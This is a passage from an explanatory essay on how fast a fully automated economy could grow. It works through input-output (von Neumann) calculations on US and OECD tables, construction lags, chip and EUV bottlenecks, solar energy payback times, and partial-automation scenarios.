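Car factories are also quicker to build than some other plants an automated economy needs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says a large data centre typically takes one to two years, although xAI finished its Colossus cluster in 122 days. Large US power plants have taken two to six years. US chip factories took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, not counting permits, and Epoch AI estimates four to five years in total for a new cutting-edge one. Epoch AI accepts that automation could shorten these times, but doubts it will do so enough to prevent a slowdown in the growth of AI computing. Some of the paper's figures include planning and queues, so they overstate the lag in the growth equation.

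AI may save the most time in the stages that affect that lag least. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who works on chip yields, predicts that AI will make facility design and planning about ten times faster, but much of that work comes before the heavy spending. Concrete still has to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory needs time to reduce its defect rate. A record-breaking project can also get crews and equipment ahead of other projects, which isn't possible for every project in an economy at once.

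A one-year doubling time doesn't depend much on AI building faster than people do. *Part 1* says that most factories now take one to two years to build, which means effective lags of six months to a year. With a 1.2-month equipment lag, its table gives growth of 0.59–0.66 a year and a doubling time of 13 to 14 months. Construction speed matters far more for forecasts of faster doubling. With an sA of 2 and no depreciation, an economy would double in about four months if new capital started work at once, in six months with a three-month lag, and in ten months with a one-year lag.

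## Computing the maximum growth rate from input-output tables

The formula g = sA − δ treats the economy as one factory with an average output per unit of capital, A. That average includes hotels, hospitals and shops, which don't help build machines. The fastest possible growth depends on the industries that make capital goods and on everything those industries buy. A machine-tool factory buys steel, the steel mill buys electricity, and the power company buys turbines. If one of these suppliers needs a lot of capital, none of them can grow as fast, even if the machine-tool factory needs little.

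Input-output tables record these purchases. Statisticians ask firms what they buy and from which industries, and add up the answers. Each industry's column then lists what the industry uses to produce a dollar of output. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used his tables in 1945 to predict US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

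John von Neumann worked out the maximum rate at which an economy with such recipes can grow. In the automated version of his model, people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate, which economists call balanced growth. No industry then runs short of what it buys from the others.

### A two-industry economy

Suppose an economy has only two industries, machines and energy. Robots do all the work and count as machines. The table gives an invented recipe for each industry.

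| Needed per $1 of yearly output | Machine industry | Energy industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machine parts used up | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Energy used up | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Machines held as capital | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| Wear on that capital, at 5% a year | $0.05 | $0.20 |

At first the economy produces $40 billion of machines and $70 billion of energy a year, using $320 billion of capital. The two industries use up $24 billion of the machines as parts, and the other $16 billion replace worn-out capital, so the economy doesn't grow. The industries use $22 billion of the energy, and households consume the remaining $48 billion. Value added is $64 billion, so A is 64/320 = 0.20. If the owners reinvested everything, the one-factory formula would give growth of 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 a year and a doubling time of 4.6 years.

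That answer is wrong, because nobody can build a power plant out of the energy that households give up. To grow, the economy has to make more machines and less energy. The best mix takes four steps to find:

1. Each $1 of machines takes $0.20 of energy, and the energy industry uses a fifth of its own output. It therefore has to produce $0.25 of energy for every $1 of machines.
2. The two industries together use up $0.25 + 0.25 × $0.20 = $0.30 of parts.
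3. They need $1.00 + 0.25 × $4.00 = $2.00 of capital, of which $0.10 wears out each year.
4. Of each $1 of machines, $1.00 − $0.30 − $0.10 = $0.60 is left to add to $2.00 of capital, so growth is 0.60/2.00 = 0.30 a year.

The economy can double in 2.3 years, half the time that the average A implied. Machines make up 80% of its output, compared with 36% before.

Looking at the machine industry alone instead overestimates the growth rate. The industry has $0.55 of value added per dollar of capital, which suggests growth of 0.50 a year after subtracting wear. But it could grow that fast only if its energy supply expanded without new power plants.

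Prices don't affect the maximum growth rate. If the price of energy doubles, each dollar of machine output requires $0.40 of energy, and each dollar of energy output requires only $0.10 of parts and $2.00 of capital. Repeating the four steps gives $0.50 of energy for every $1 of machines and the same growth rate of 0.30.

The average A depends on prices. If energy were twice as expensive, the original economy would have value added of $112 billion on the same capital, so A would rise from 0.20 to 0.35 and A − δ would be 0.30, the correct growth rate. At the old prices, machine makers earned 50% a year on their capital after depreciation and energy producers earned 10%, but at the new prices both earn 30%. Von Neumann showed that when prices equalise returns across industries, the common return equals the maximum growth rate. A single A would therefore be enough if we knew the prices of a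 fully automated economy, but official statistics use today's prices.

### The general form

With more industries, the same bookkeeping takes three tables, or matrices. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, **U** lists the goods it uses up, **B** the goods it holds as capital, and **R** the goods it needs to replace worn-out capital. If **x** is the list of industry outputs, balanced growth with full reinvestment requires

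**x** = **Ux** + **Rx** + g**Bx**.

Every good that the economy produces goes into current production, replacement or expansion. Finding the growth rate g and output mix **x** that satisfy this condition is a generalised eigenvalue problem. If every industry depends on every other, directly or through suppliers, then by the Perron–Frobenius theorem only one growth rate allows all the outputs to be positive, and this rate is the maximum.

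A computer can find g by iteration. It starts with any mix of industry outputs, **x**, and calculates the capital they require, **Bx**. It then calculates how much each industry must produce for the economy to add that much capital in one year, after covering materials and depreciation. Those outputs become the next mix. Once the proportions stop changing, each round multiplies every output by 1/g. In the two-industry economy, the first round turns outputs of $40 billion and $70 billion into $533 billion and $133 billion. The second multiplies both by 3.33, so g is 1/3.33, or 0.30.

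### Results for the United States

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to US data for 2017, the latest year with detailed tables. The tables cover 402 industries, and the calculation uses the 398 whose product and industry codes match.

The capital figures come from BEA, which reports equipment and structures for about 70 broad industries and divides them into about 60 types of asset. Part 1 assigns each type to the industry that makes it, so a trucking company's vehicles count as demand for the output of vehicle makers. Depreciation varies by asset, so it is around 3% a year for utilities, which own mostly power plants and transmission lines, and above 15% for electronics manufacturers. Roads, water systems and public power companies add $7 trillion to the $27 trillion of private capital.

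Two extra industries, robot makers and data centres, supply the robots and computing that replace human labour. Robot makers buy a blend of what the machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical equipment industries buy, and need as much plant as car makers do. Data centres own the servers and sell computing to every other industry.

The growth rate also depends on how many hours plants run. The Census Bureau asks manufacturers how much they produce now, and how much they could produce without adding shifts and in a national emergency, working around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. Part 1 adds a theoretical limit in which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. The table gives the growth rate in each case, with the doubling time in brackets.

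| Use of plant | Free labour | $30,000 robots and central computing estimate | Ten times those costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
| Full production on existing shifts | 0.77 (11 months) | 0.72 (12 months) | 0.42 (20 months) |
| Around the clock, with maintenance stops | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| All 168 hours a week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

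Longer hours raise growth because the same plant produces more, although each ton of steel still takes as much ore and electricity. In the two-industry economy, running all plants twice as long would halve the capital needed to produce each dollar of machines to $1.00 and raise growth from 0.30 to 0.65.

According to Part 1, an automated economy would probably fall somewhere between the last two rows, because robots can service machines faster than people do but furnaces still have to cool. The last row is far from current practice, especially outside manufacturing. Construction works a 40-hour week in these data, so its equipment would run more than four times as long in the 168-hour case. Utilities already run for the equivalent of 140 hours a week, so they would gain much less.

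All of these are maximum rates, before any allowance for consumption, construction lags or costlier mining. According to a note posted with Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the analysis shows that such growth is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. This is a fair objection to any von Neumann calculation, because the method assumes full automation and full reinvestment without estimating the probability of either.

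The rates also measure growth in physical output rather than GDP. Binder doesn't convert them to GDP growth, because machines that build more machines would make manufactured goods far cheaper, and GDP depends on the prices used to add goods together.

### The shift towards machinery and metals

The fastest-growing economy would look very different from today's. The table compares shares of output in *Part 1*, using the central costs of robots and computing.

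| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 |

These six industries go from a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. The exact shares are less reliable than the direction of change, because they use today's prices. An economy that starts with so little machinery would take years to reach the maximum rate.

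The mix also determines which jobs machines must be able to do. Construction, machining and assembly matter a great deal, but medicine, law and childcare don't affect the maximum rate because factories staffed by robots don't need them.

### The same calculation for other countries

To find out whether the United States is unusual, *Part 1* repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables with 45 industries. In 16 of them, the maximum growth rate ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with a mean of 0.54. Doubling times range from 1.0 to 1.8 years.

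Part 1 excludes Ireland and the United Kingdom from the mean. Ireland's rate of 1.14 is too high because multinational companies book profits there, which inflates output relative to the capital actually in the country. The UK's rate of 0.92 appears to reflect faulty capital data. Excluding both countries lowers the mean, which would otherwise be 0.60.

The broad categories in these tables lower the calculated growth rates. For the United States, the rate is 0.54, compared with 0.57 in the 71-industry tables that *Part 2* uses and 0.61 in the full set. A broad category averages industries that need a lot of capital with others that need little, and fast growth may mainly require the ones that need little. A typical OECD country would probably come closer to 0.6 with finer tables.

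This check makes it unlikely that a quirk of American statistics explains the result. It is weaker evidence for the method, because a mistaken assumption would affect the result for every country.

### Why 1947 methods allow faster growth

Part 3 of the series calculates the free-labour growth rate from historical US tables and finds that it has more than halved since 1947. The rate fell because manufacturers spent seven decades replacing workers with equipment. This raised both output per worker and the capital needed per unit of output, but only the second affects the growth rate when labour is free.

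Part 3 gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a 2017 mill that produces as much with five workers and far more machinery. At the earlier figure of $10,500 per machine worker, staffing the old mill costs $472,500 more, so the old design is better for growth if the rest of the plant is cheaper by more than that. If machine workers cost ten times as much, the rest of the plant has to be more than $4.7 million cheaper, so expensive robots would remove much of the advantage of old methods.

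This account is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines' productivity at individual tasks has improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Machines can get better at each task while the economy needs more of them, because they do more of the work. Jones and Tonetti also find that most of the productivity gain came from giving machines more tasks. If US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the growth in their overall productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared.

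A future economy could use old methods for some goods and new ones for others. Part 3 uses 97 goods that are similar enough across the decades to compare, such as electricity and aluminium. A computer then selects, from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, the recipes that give the fastest growth. This is closer to von Neumann's original model, which allowed several ways to make each good. Choosing a recipe from one year means using that year's whole supply chain, so a 1972 smelter also has to use 1972 construction methods. The recipes for robots and computers always come from 2017.

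With AI-shortened construction times and no offices or other facilities for human staff, the 2017 recipes alone give growth of 0.88 a year, or a doubling time of 9.5 months. Allowing older recipes only for goods that can be compared reliably in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours (see Part 3), raises growth to 1.12 a year and shortens the doubling time to 7.4 months. Comparing more goods, some of them by inflation-adjusted sales, and adding better management and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment raises growth to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year, which gives a doubling time of less than five months. The most useful old recipes are for heavy industrial goods, where capital requirements have risen most.

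Some of the 1947 advantage may come from the data rather than the methods. After years of depression and war, much American plant was old, so its recorded value was low even if it still worked well. Factories may also have been running closer to capacity than in 2017, whereas Part 3 assumes the same scope for longer hours in every year. Either effect would make 1947 capital look more productive than it would be if an automated economy had to build it new.

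### Fixed recipes and dollar values

The main calculation assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 recipe, even though robots would make labour far cheaper. This is mostly a cautious assumption for a maximum growth rate, because firms could keep using the 2017 recipes and would switch only to better ones. The older recipes show that better ones may already be available.

The assumption is less conservative about scale. Machinery's share of output has to rise 16-fold, and the calculation assumes that the additional factories need the same inputs per dollar as today's average. Binder argues that larger volumes would make production more efficient, which is plausible for machinery. Mining is the clearest exception, because mines have to move to worse deposits.

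Critics also object that the tables measure dollars, whereas growth requires tons of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. The two-industry example partly answers this objection, since doubling the price of energy left the growth rate unchanged. Changing any other price would also leave it unchanged, provided every buyer pays the same price for the same good.

Even a detailed category contains different goods. A dollar's worth of semiconductors could be a simple sensor or part of an AI processor. If the processor has a much higher profit margin, a dollar's worth of it takes less material and equipment to produce than the category's average, so the calculation overstates the material and equipment needed. If the processor needs an unusually expensive factory, the calculation understates them.

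The capital figures are less detailed than the materials figures. BEA reports capital only for broad industries, so *Part 1* assigns the same capital per dollar of output to makers of machine tools and makers of air conditioners. It also counts only equipment and structures, leaving out software and inventories. A growing economy needs larger stocks of parts and materials too, so this omission makes the growth rates somewhat too high.

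### Whether advanced chips would hold growth back

These weaknesses matter most for AI chips. The calculation uses the whole electronics industry's capital figure for chip makers, although their factories are among the most expensive anywhere. It also assumes that the United States makes everything itself by American methods, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading AI chips. TSMC's most advanced factories rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and chip makers began using them in volume after 2017.

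*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts the price of an EUV machine at about $300 million and the delivery time at 12 to 18 months. If ASML ships 65 machines this year, an economy that doubled every year would need 130 next year and about 2,000 five years from now. According to the post, AI also can't replace physical tests, because thousands of production steps interact in ways that engineers don't fully understand. A factory has to process real wafers to discover why some chips fail.

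When a reader suggested that chips might be the main bottleneck, Binder (posting as djbinder) replied that chips make up only a small part of the physical capital, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that expanding the industry could offset longer delivery times. The arithmetic supports this for an economy already in balanced growth. At $300 million each, 65 machines cost $19.5 billion, about 0.1% of yearly US output. With growth of 0.56 a year and an 18-month delivery time, orders placed today would have to be 2.3 times today's deliveries. That would be a lot for one company but would use few of the economy's resources.

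The number of chips needed is a larger uncertainty. At Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, replacing 180 million workers would take about 1.4 million servers costing $590 billion, less than 2% of the $34 trillion capital stock. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing, the servers would cost $59 trillion, more than all the other capital combined. Djbinder accepts that a thousandfold increase could slow growth a great deal, but expects falling costs to solve the problem fairly quickly.

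Evidence from the chip industry mostly concerns the next few years. Stratechery quotes a TSMC speaker saying that cloud companies planned their power supply five or six years ago and now see the supply of TSMC's silicon as their bottleneck. This shows that chip capacity can fall behind demand when companies don't build enough in advance, but not how fast capacity could grow if a much larger share of the economy worked on expanding it.

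In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify skilled people as the limit over the next decade. They conclude that a significant expansion is plausible, but that manufacturing capacity is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 calculations in total by 2034. That ceiling is far above the roughly 10^30 calculations a year needed to replace the entire US workforce at Carlsmith's central estimate. Full automation would also supply engineers, although they would still have to wait for the results of physical tests.

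Chips therefore look more likely to delay the first few doublings than to lower the maximum growth rate. But this depends on how much capital the whole chip supply chain needs, including ASML's suppliers. The tables don't separate that chain from the rest of industry, and Djbinder concedes that the calculation could have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

### How far to trust the calculation

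*Part 1* acknowledges that AI wrote much of its appendices, which explain the method and are less polished than the main text. A mistake there could be hard to notice, and the series has some inconsistencies. The one-week payback period doesn't follow from the server's price, and *Part 3* quotes a growth rate of 0.63 from *Part 1* for a case where *Part 1*'s own table gives 0.66. In May 2026 Binder revised the robot and computing figures, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

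None of these changes affects the conclusion that the economy could double in one to two years. The tables are public, so other researchers can repeat the work. The earlier calculation, which uses the total capital stock and none of the 398 recipes, gives a similar doubling time when it leaves out homes (1.5 years, compared with 1.2 from the full tables).

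## Payback measured in energy

Input-output tables measure goods in dollars, but physical quantities alone can also set a limit on growth. The *energy payback time* of a power source is how long the source takes to produce the energy used to build it, from mining the ore to installing the equipment. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, so its energy payback time is ten days.

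The inverse of an energy source's payback time caps the growth rate of any economy that depends on that source, even if labour and machines are free. This is the formula g = 1/P from the robot example, with energy in place of money. If solar panels have a payback time of ten days and all their energy goes into making more panels, the stock grows continuously at 10% a day and doubles in 6.9 days. Wear and other uses of the energy slow this growth.

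An industry can exceed its cap for a while if it gets energy from elsewhere. *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance* (Louwen, van Sark and colleagues, 2016) describes how solar power did so. A stock of panels growing at g, with a payback time of P, needs g × P times its own output to expand. If g × P is above 1, the industry uses more energy than it delivers. Research described in pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013) found that in about 2008 the industry was using 75% more energy than its panels produced, which suggests that g × P was roughly 1.75. Other power plants supplied the difference.

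Payback times have since become much shorter. Louwen and colleagues estimate that they fell from around five years in 1992 to about one year at the time of writing. Philipps and Warmuth (2026), in *Photovoltaics Report*, also give about one year, and say the market is growing by about 27% a year. If installed capacity grows at that rate, making the new panels uses about a quarter of the energy the existing ones produce. An economy that ran only on solar power could not exceed the cap, because it would have no other source of energy.

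### A cap for every industry

Steel mills need steel and machine-tool makers need machine tools, so every industry has a payback time in its own product. This is the time its capital takes to produce enough of that product to replace itself, including whatever its suppliers use. Part 4 calculates these times from the 2017 US tables with the matrix method. As in Part 3, plants run around the clock except for maintenance and have no facilities for human staff. A second version of the economy replaces fossil fuels with electricity from utility-scale solar panels.

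| Industry | Payback, current energy supply | Growth cap | Payback, electrified with solar | Growth cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 years | 9.0 | 0.011 years | 88.6 |
| Power generation | 0.082 years | 12.3 | 1.566 years | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 years | 12.6 | 0.079 years | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 years | 20.1 | 0.053 years | 19.0 |
| Computing | 0.028 years | 35.8 | 0.028 years | 35.6 |
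| **Whole economy** | | **1.15** | | **0.48** |

The payback time for power generation rises from one month to almost 19. One reason is probably that most of the energy used to build today's power plants comes from burning fuel in furnaces and kilns, and this energy is counted as electricity only in the electrified economy. Solar farms also need more equipment than gas plants for each kilowatt-hour they generate.

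Switching from fossil fuels to solar lengthens the economy's doubling time from 7 months to 17, assuming full reinvestment and no construction lags. Binder warns that growth at the faster rate would cause vast carbon dioxide emissions long before fossil fuel reserves ran out.

In both versions, the whole economy grows more slowly than its slowest industry would on its own. The earlier two-industry economy shows why. Adding $1 to its stock of machines takes $1.67 of machine output and $0.42 of energy, once we include parts and wear. The two payback times follow from this:

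- Producing an extra $1 of machines a year requires $1 of capital, which takes $1.67 of machine output. The payback time is 1.67 years.
- Producing an extra $1 of energy a year requires $4 of capital, which takes 4 × $0.42 = $1.67 of energy. The payback time is again 1.67 years.

Each industry therefore has a cap of 0.60 a year, but the economy grows at only 0.30. An industry could reach its cap only if it received every new machine, and in balanced growth each industry receives half of them.

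With the current energy supply, hundreds of industries share the new capital, so the economy grows at about an eighth of the lowest cap in the table. With solar, power generation is so much slower to reproduce than anything else that it largely determines the economy's growth rate, which is three-quarters of the cap.

### Two ways to count the energy

Most published payback times for solar are closer to one year than to 1.6. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz et al., 2024) reports 1.0 years for a European rooftop system with monocrystalline silicon panels, the most common kind, and 0.8 years for cadmium telluride panels. Location matters more than panel type. According to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021), the same rooftop system has an energy payback time of 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

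The accounting convention can matter even more. Analysts usually count the energy used to make panels as *primary energy*, which includes the fuel power stations burned to generate the factories' electricity. They can count the panels' output in two ways. IEA PVPS's *Methodological Guidelines on Net Energy Analysis of Photovoltaic Electricity* (2021) describes a ground-mounted system that takes 3,130 MJ of primary energy per square metre to build and generates 26,400 MJ of electricity over 30 years, or 880 MJ a year.

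- Counting the electricity delivered, payback takes 3,130/880 = 3.6 years.
- Counting the fuel that the electricity replaces, payback takes 1.07 years. A grid that turns 30% of its fuel energy into electricity would burn 2,933 MJ to generate 880 MJ.

The same panels thus appear to cap growth at either 0.28 or 0.94 a year. According to Part 4, delivered electricity is the more relevant measure because it is what an electrified economy has available. But the 3.6-year figure counts energy input as fuel and output as electricity, and a solar-powered factory would not need a power station's fuel.

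For an all-electric economy, the energy used to make the panels and the energy they produce should both be measured as electricity. If the panel factories and their suppliers used only electricity, the 3,130 MJ of fuel would correspond to 939 MJ of electricity, and payback would take 1.07 years. If they used only heat from fuel, and electric heating replaced it one for one, payback would take 3.6 years. The 1.6 years in Part 4 would fit if about four-fifths of the primary energy went into generating electricity. That is plausible, since the figures used by Stucki and colleagues show that purifying a kilogram of silicon takes 52 kilowatt-hours of electricity and only 12 of heat.

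Storage can change the answer much more. The published figures above cover panels that deliver power only when the sun shines. Beck (2026), in *Photovoltaics beyond the panel*, estimates the energy needed for a continuous supply in Central Europe from 80% wind and 20% solar. Without storage or backup, the system returns 10.7 to 16 times the energy invested in it. With 24 hours of battery storage, it returns only 0.7 to 2.3 times. Over 30 years, a return of 2.3 means building and maintaining the system uses 13 years of its output, and a return below 1 means it never pays back. Storing energy between seasons as hydrogen gives a return of 3.4 to 7.7.

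An automated economy could reduce its need for seasonal storage by building in sunny places, or for overnight storage by stopping some of its factories at night. But stopping factories lowers output per unit of capital, which also slows growth.

### A solar system designed to reproduce quickly

Part 4 also estimates how short the payback time could become with decades of engineering advances. Producing materials more efficiently would have a limited effect, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum. Most of the improvement comes from using less material. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years or more, but panels that last one year are good enough if the stock doubles every few weeks.

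The proposed panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and is stapled to the ground. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and a transmission line carries it 1,000 km. Building the whole system takes 0.90 MJ of energy per watt of average delivered power. One watt supplies 0.0864 MJ a day, so the system takes 10.4 days to deliver the energy used to build it.

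This estimate may be somewhat too long for an all-electric economy, because it counts the energy used to make materials as primary energy but counts output as electricity. But it leaves out the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and vehicles that produce and install the system.

### Adding the factories

The earlier write-off correction also applies here, so we spread the energy used to build the factories over their average age, which is about 1/g if we ignore wear. For each step in production, Part 4 estimates how long the equipment must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. The estimate for aluminium smelting is 16 days.

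Smelting accounts for 2.97 days of the 10.4-day payback time. Adding the energy used to build the smelters contributes another 2.97 × 16 × g days, where g is the growth rate per day. The same calculation for every step gives a total payback time of a + bg. Here a is the direct payback time, 10.4 days, and b is the sum of the capital terms, 154 days squared. Growth is the inverse of payback, so g = 1/(a + bg), or

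bg² + ag = 1.

The positive solution is

g = [√(a² + 4b) − a] / 2b.

With these values, the square root is 26.9 and g is (26.9 − 10.4)/308 = 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. If the factories took no energy to build, g would be 1/10.4 = 0.096 a day, or 35 a year. Including that energy raises the payback time from 10.4 to 18.7 days and the doubling time from 7 to 13 days.

The factories also reduce the benefit of a lighter solar power system. Halving a to 5.2 days without changing b would raise growth by only 22%, whereas it would double growth if the factories took no energy to build. The simplest design in Part 4, with no storage or long-distance transmission, has a direct payback time of 1.7 days but still takes 6.7 days to double.

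Time spent processing materials and building factories lowers the main design's growth rate from 20 to 16 a year, which gives a doubling time of 16 days. Across all four designs, with and without storage and long-distance transmission, the doubling time is between 9 and 23 days. Allowing up to 12 days of transport and waiting between steps raises the upper end to about a month.

### What the two-week doubling time assumes

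The design depends on technology that nobody has yet built at scale. Its perovskite cells would have to survive a year outdoors behind a thin plastic film. Its batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but tests so far have run for only hundreds of hours. If the panels or batteries failed after a few weeks, the economy would have to use much of its energy to replace them.

The factories are hypothetical too. Binder used Claude to help design the solar power system, work out the lightest plant that could do each job for a year, and estimate how long each would take to build. By these estimates, most of the plants are one to six times lighter than today's, relative to the energy passing through them. Transport vehicles are 19 times lighter, mainly because they would run around the clock. With the capital requirements of today's industries, the system would double in 32 days, not counting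 construction lags. So the conclusion that solar power could double within weeks depends on the lightweight panels and batteries but not on the lighter factories.

The expansion also requires enough robots to install the panels and run the factories. Materials are another limit, because the design would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts. Reaching that level from 18 terawatts, the world's current power use, takes 2.5 doublings, or about six weeks at the 16-day rate. Part 4 suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium, but producers would need those alternatives ready almost as soon as the expansion began.

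The largest assumption is that no other industry limits growth more tightly. When Part 4 makes energy free in the economy with the current energy supply, growth rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so doubling still takes five and a half months. For the whole economy to double in two weeks, the industries that make steel, machine tools and everything else would need redesigns as radical as the one for solar power. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from physical principles.

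## When output per unit of capital does not stay constant

The equation g = sA − δ gives a steady doubling time only if output per unit of capital, A, stays constant as capital grows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticises this condition as a "knife edge". If output is proportional to K^a, where K is the capital stock, A is constant only when a is exactly 1. If a is below 1, A falls with every doubling of capital and growth eventually fades, while if a is above 1, growth speeds up without limit.

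No real economy is likely to have an exponent a of exactly 1, so critics are right that output per unit of capital, A, does not stay constant. But how far the exponent is from 1 matters far more to a forecast than whether it differs at all. Each doubling of capital multiplies A by 2^(a−1). An exponent of 0.95 lowers A by 3% per doubling and by 29% after ten doublings, when capital has grown about a thousandfold. An exponent of 0.7 lowers A by 19% per doubling and by 88% after ten.

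### What a robot earns once robots are common

Payback calculations usually value a robot's work at the wage of the worker it replaces. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses $30 an hour, which gives the six-week payback calculated earlier. Forethought starts from a manual worker's $40,000 a year and multiplies it by six, because a robot would work three times the hours and produce twice as much per hour. A $100,000 robot then earns $240,000 a year and pays back in five months.

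These values hold only for the first robots. Take the factory from the earlier example, with $2 million of ordinary capital and about nine employees who earn $70,000 each, and suppose it has a Cobb-Douglas production function with an exponent of 0.4 on ordinary capital. If n machine workers take the place of each employee and the plant stays the same, each of them earns

v = $70,000 × n^(−0.4).

| Machine workers per former employee | Yearly earnings of each | Payback at $10,500 each | Yearly earnings per dollar of ordinary capital |
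|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $70,000 | 8 weeks | $0.20 |
| 2 | $53,000 | 10 weeks | $0.30 |
| 10 | $28,000 | 20 weeks | $0.80 |
| 33 | $17,000 | 32 weeks | $1.64 |

In the last row, a dollar spent on machine workers earns as much as a dollar spent on plant. Owners then build both, and the earnings of machine workers stop falling. If all types of capital depreciate at the same rate, earnings settle at

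v = A × c,

where c is the cost of a machine worker and A is the output per unit of the whole capital stock. With today's fixed proportions of plant and labour, A is 0.48 and a machine worker ends up earning $5,000 a year. A $30,000 robot that now replaces $263,000 worth of labour would earn between $14,000 and $49,000, depending on how easily firms can use more labour and less plant. Its earnings come to depend on what it costs to build, and today's wages drop out of the calculation.

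Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar result for an economy with many kinds of work. Once machines do everything that growth depends on, wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replicate human work. Output keeps growing in proportion to computing power, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Falling earnings hurt owners who bought robots early. Someone who pays $200,000 for an early robot expects to recover the money in under three years at today's wage. If later models cost $10,500 and earnings fall to $5,000 a year, recovering the $200,000 takes 40 years.

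But the fall in earnings doesn't slow physical reproduction. With fixed proportions, the factory still produces $1 million a year from the same plant and the same number of machine workers. At today's wages, $600,000 of that goes to labour and $400,000 to the owners of the plant. Once earnings have settled, the machine workers bring in only $43,000 and the plant $957,000. The total available for reinvestment stays the same, and so does the 1.8-year doubling time with full reinvestment, even though the machine workers' payback period has risen from eight weeks to 2.1 years.

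The Foundation for American Innovation expects diminishing returns even with unlimited AI workers. Its example is Qatar, where a nearly unlimited supply of migrants makes each additional worker worth very little to employers. The same thing happens in the table, where the workforce grows 33-fold and the plant doesn't grow at all. In an automated economy, the additional workers can also build plant, and their earnings stop falling once the workforce and the plant grow together.

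In a model by Trammell and Korinek, owners start to build robots once ordinary capital per worker exceeds c × α/(1 − α), where c is the cost of a robot that replaces one worker and α is the exponent on ordinary capital. The factory has $233,000 of capital per employee and an α of 0.4, so robots are worth building if they cost less than $350,000 each. At $700,000, owners would wait until capital per worker had doubled, which takes 35 years at 2% growth. Robots that can do all human work would therefore eventually become worth building even if their price never fell.

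### When people still do some of the work

The calculations so far assume that machines can do every task. Latham-Proença estimates growth under partial automation by interpolating between ordinary growth and the 18% benchmark for full automation:

g + δ = (g₀ + δ)^(1−u) × (g₁ + δ)^u.

Here u is the share of today's human tasks that machines have taken over, g₀ is growth before automation (2%), g₁ is growth under full automation (18%) and δ is depreciation (5%). If machines take over 75% of the tasks, gross growth is 0.07^0.25 × 0.23^0.75 = 0.171, and subtracting depreciation leaves net growth of 12.1%. If they take over 50%, net growth is 7.7%.

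Automating each additional tenth of the tasks multiplies gross growth by about 1.13, so the first tenth adds 0.9 percentage points and the last adds 2.6. This pattern comes from the choice of interpolation. Latham-Proença, who has no useful estimate of how far automation will go, points out that the underlying task model doesn't imply it.

Growth slows again if automation stops partway. Machines keep accumulating, but they can work only on the tasks that they are able to do, while the labour available for the other tasks grows slowly. If machines do a fixed fraction f of all tasks, each doubling of capital per worker, adjusted for workers' productivity, multiplies gross growth by

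2^(−(1−f)).

If machines already do 40% of all tasks and then take over 75% of the rest, they do 85% in total, so each such doubling lowers gross growth by 10%. The table shows how growth slows if effective labour (the number of workers times their productivity) grows 2% a year and the reinvested share stays constant. It treats the interpolated rates as growth rates of capital. Output grows somewhat more slowly when people still do part of the work.

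| Share of human tasks automated | Growth when automation stops | Doubling time at that rate | Growth 10 years later | Growth 25 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% | 9.0 years | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 12.1% | 5.7 years | 9.9% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 15.4% | 4.5 years | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 18.0% | 3.9 years | 18.0% | 18.0% |

In every row but the last, growth eventually returns to 2%. The decline takes decades when machines do most of the work, so a partly automated economy could become many times larger before it slowed down. Latham-Proença applies the interpolated rates only to the transition and leaves open whether they would last.

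### Why GATE gives faster growth from partial automation

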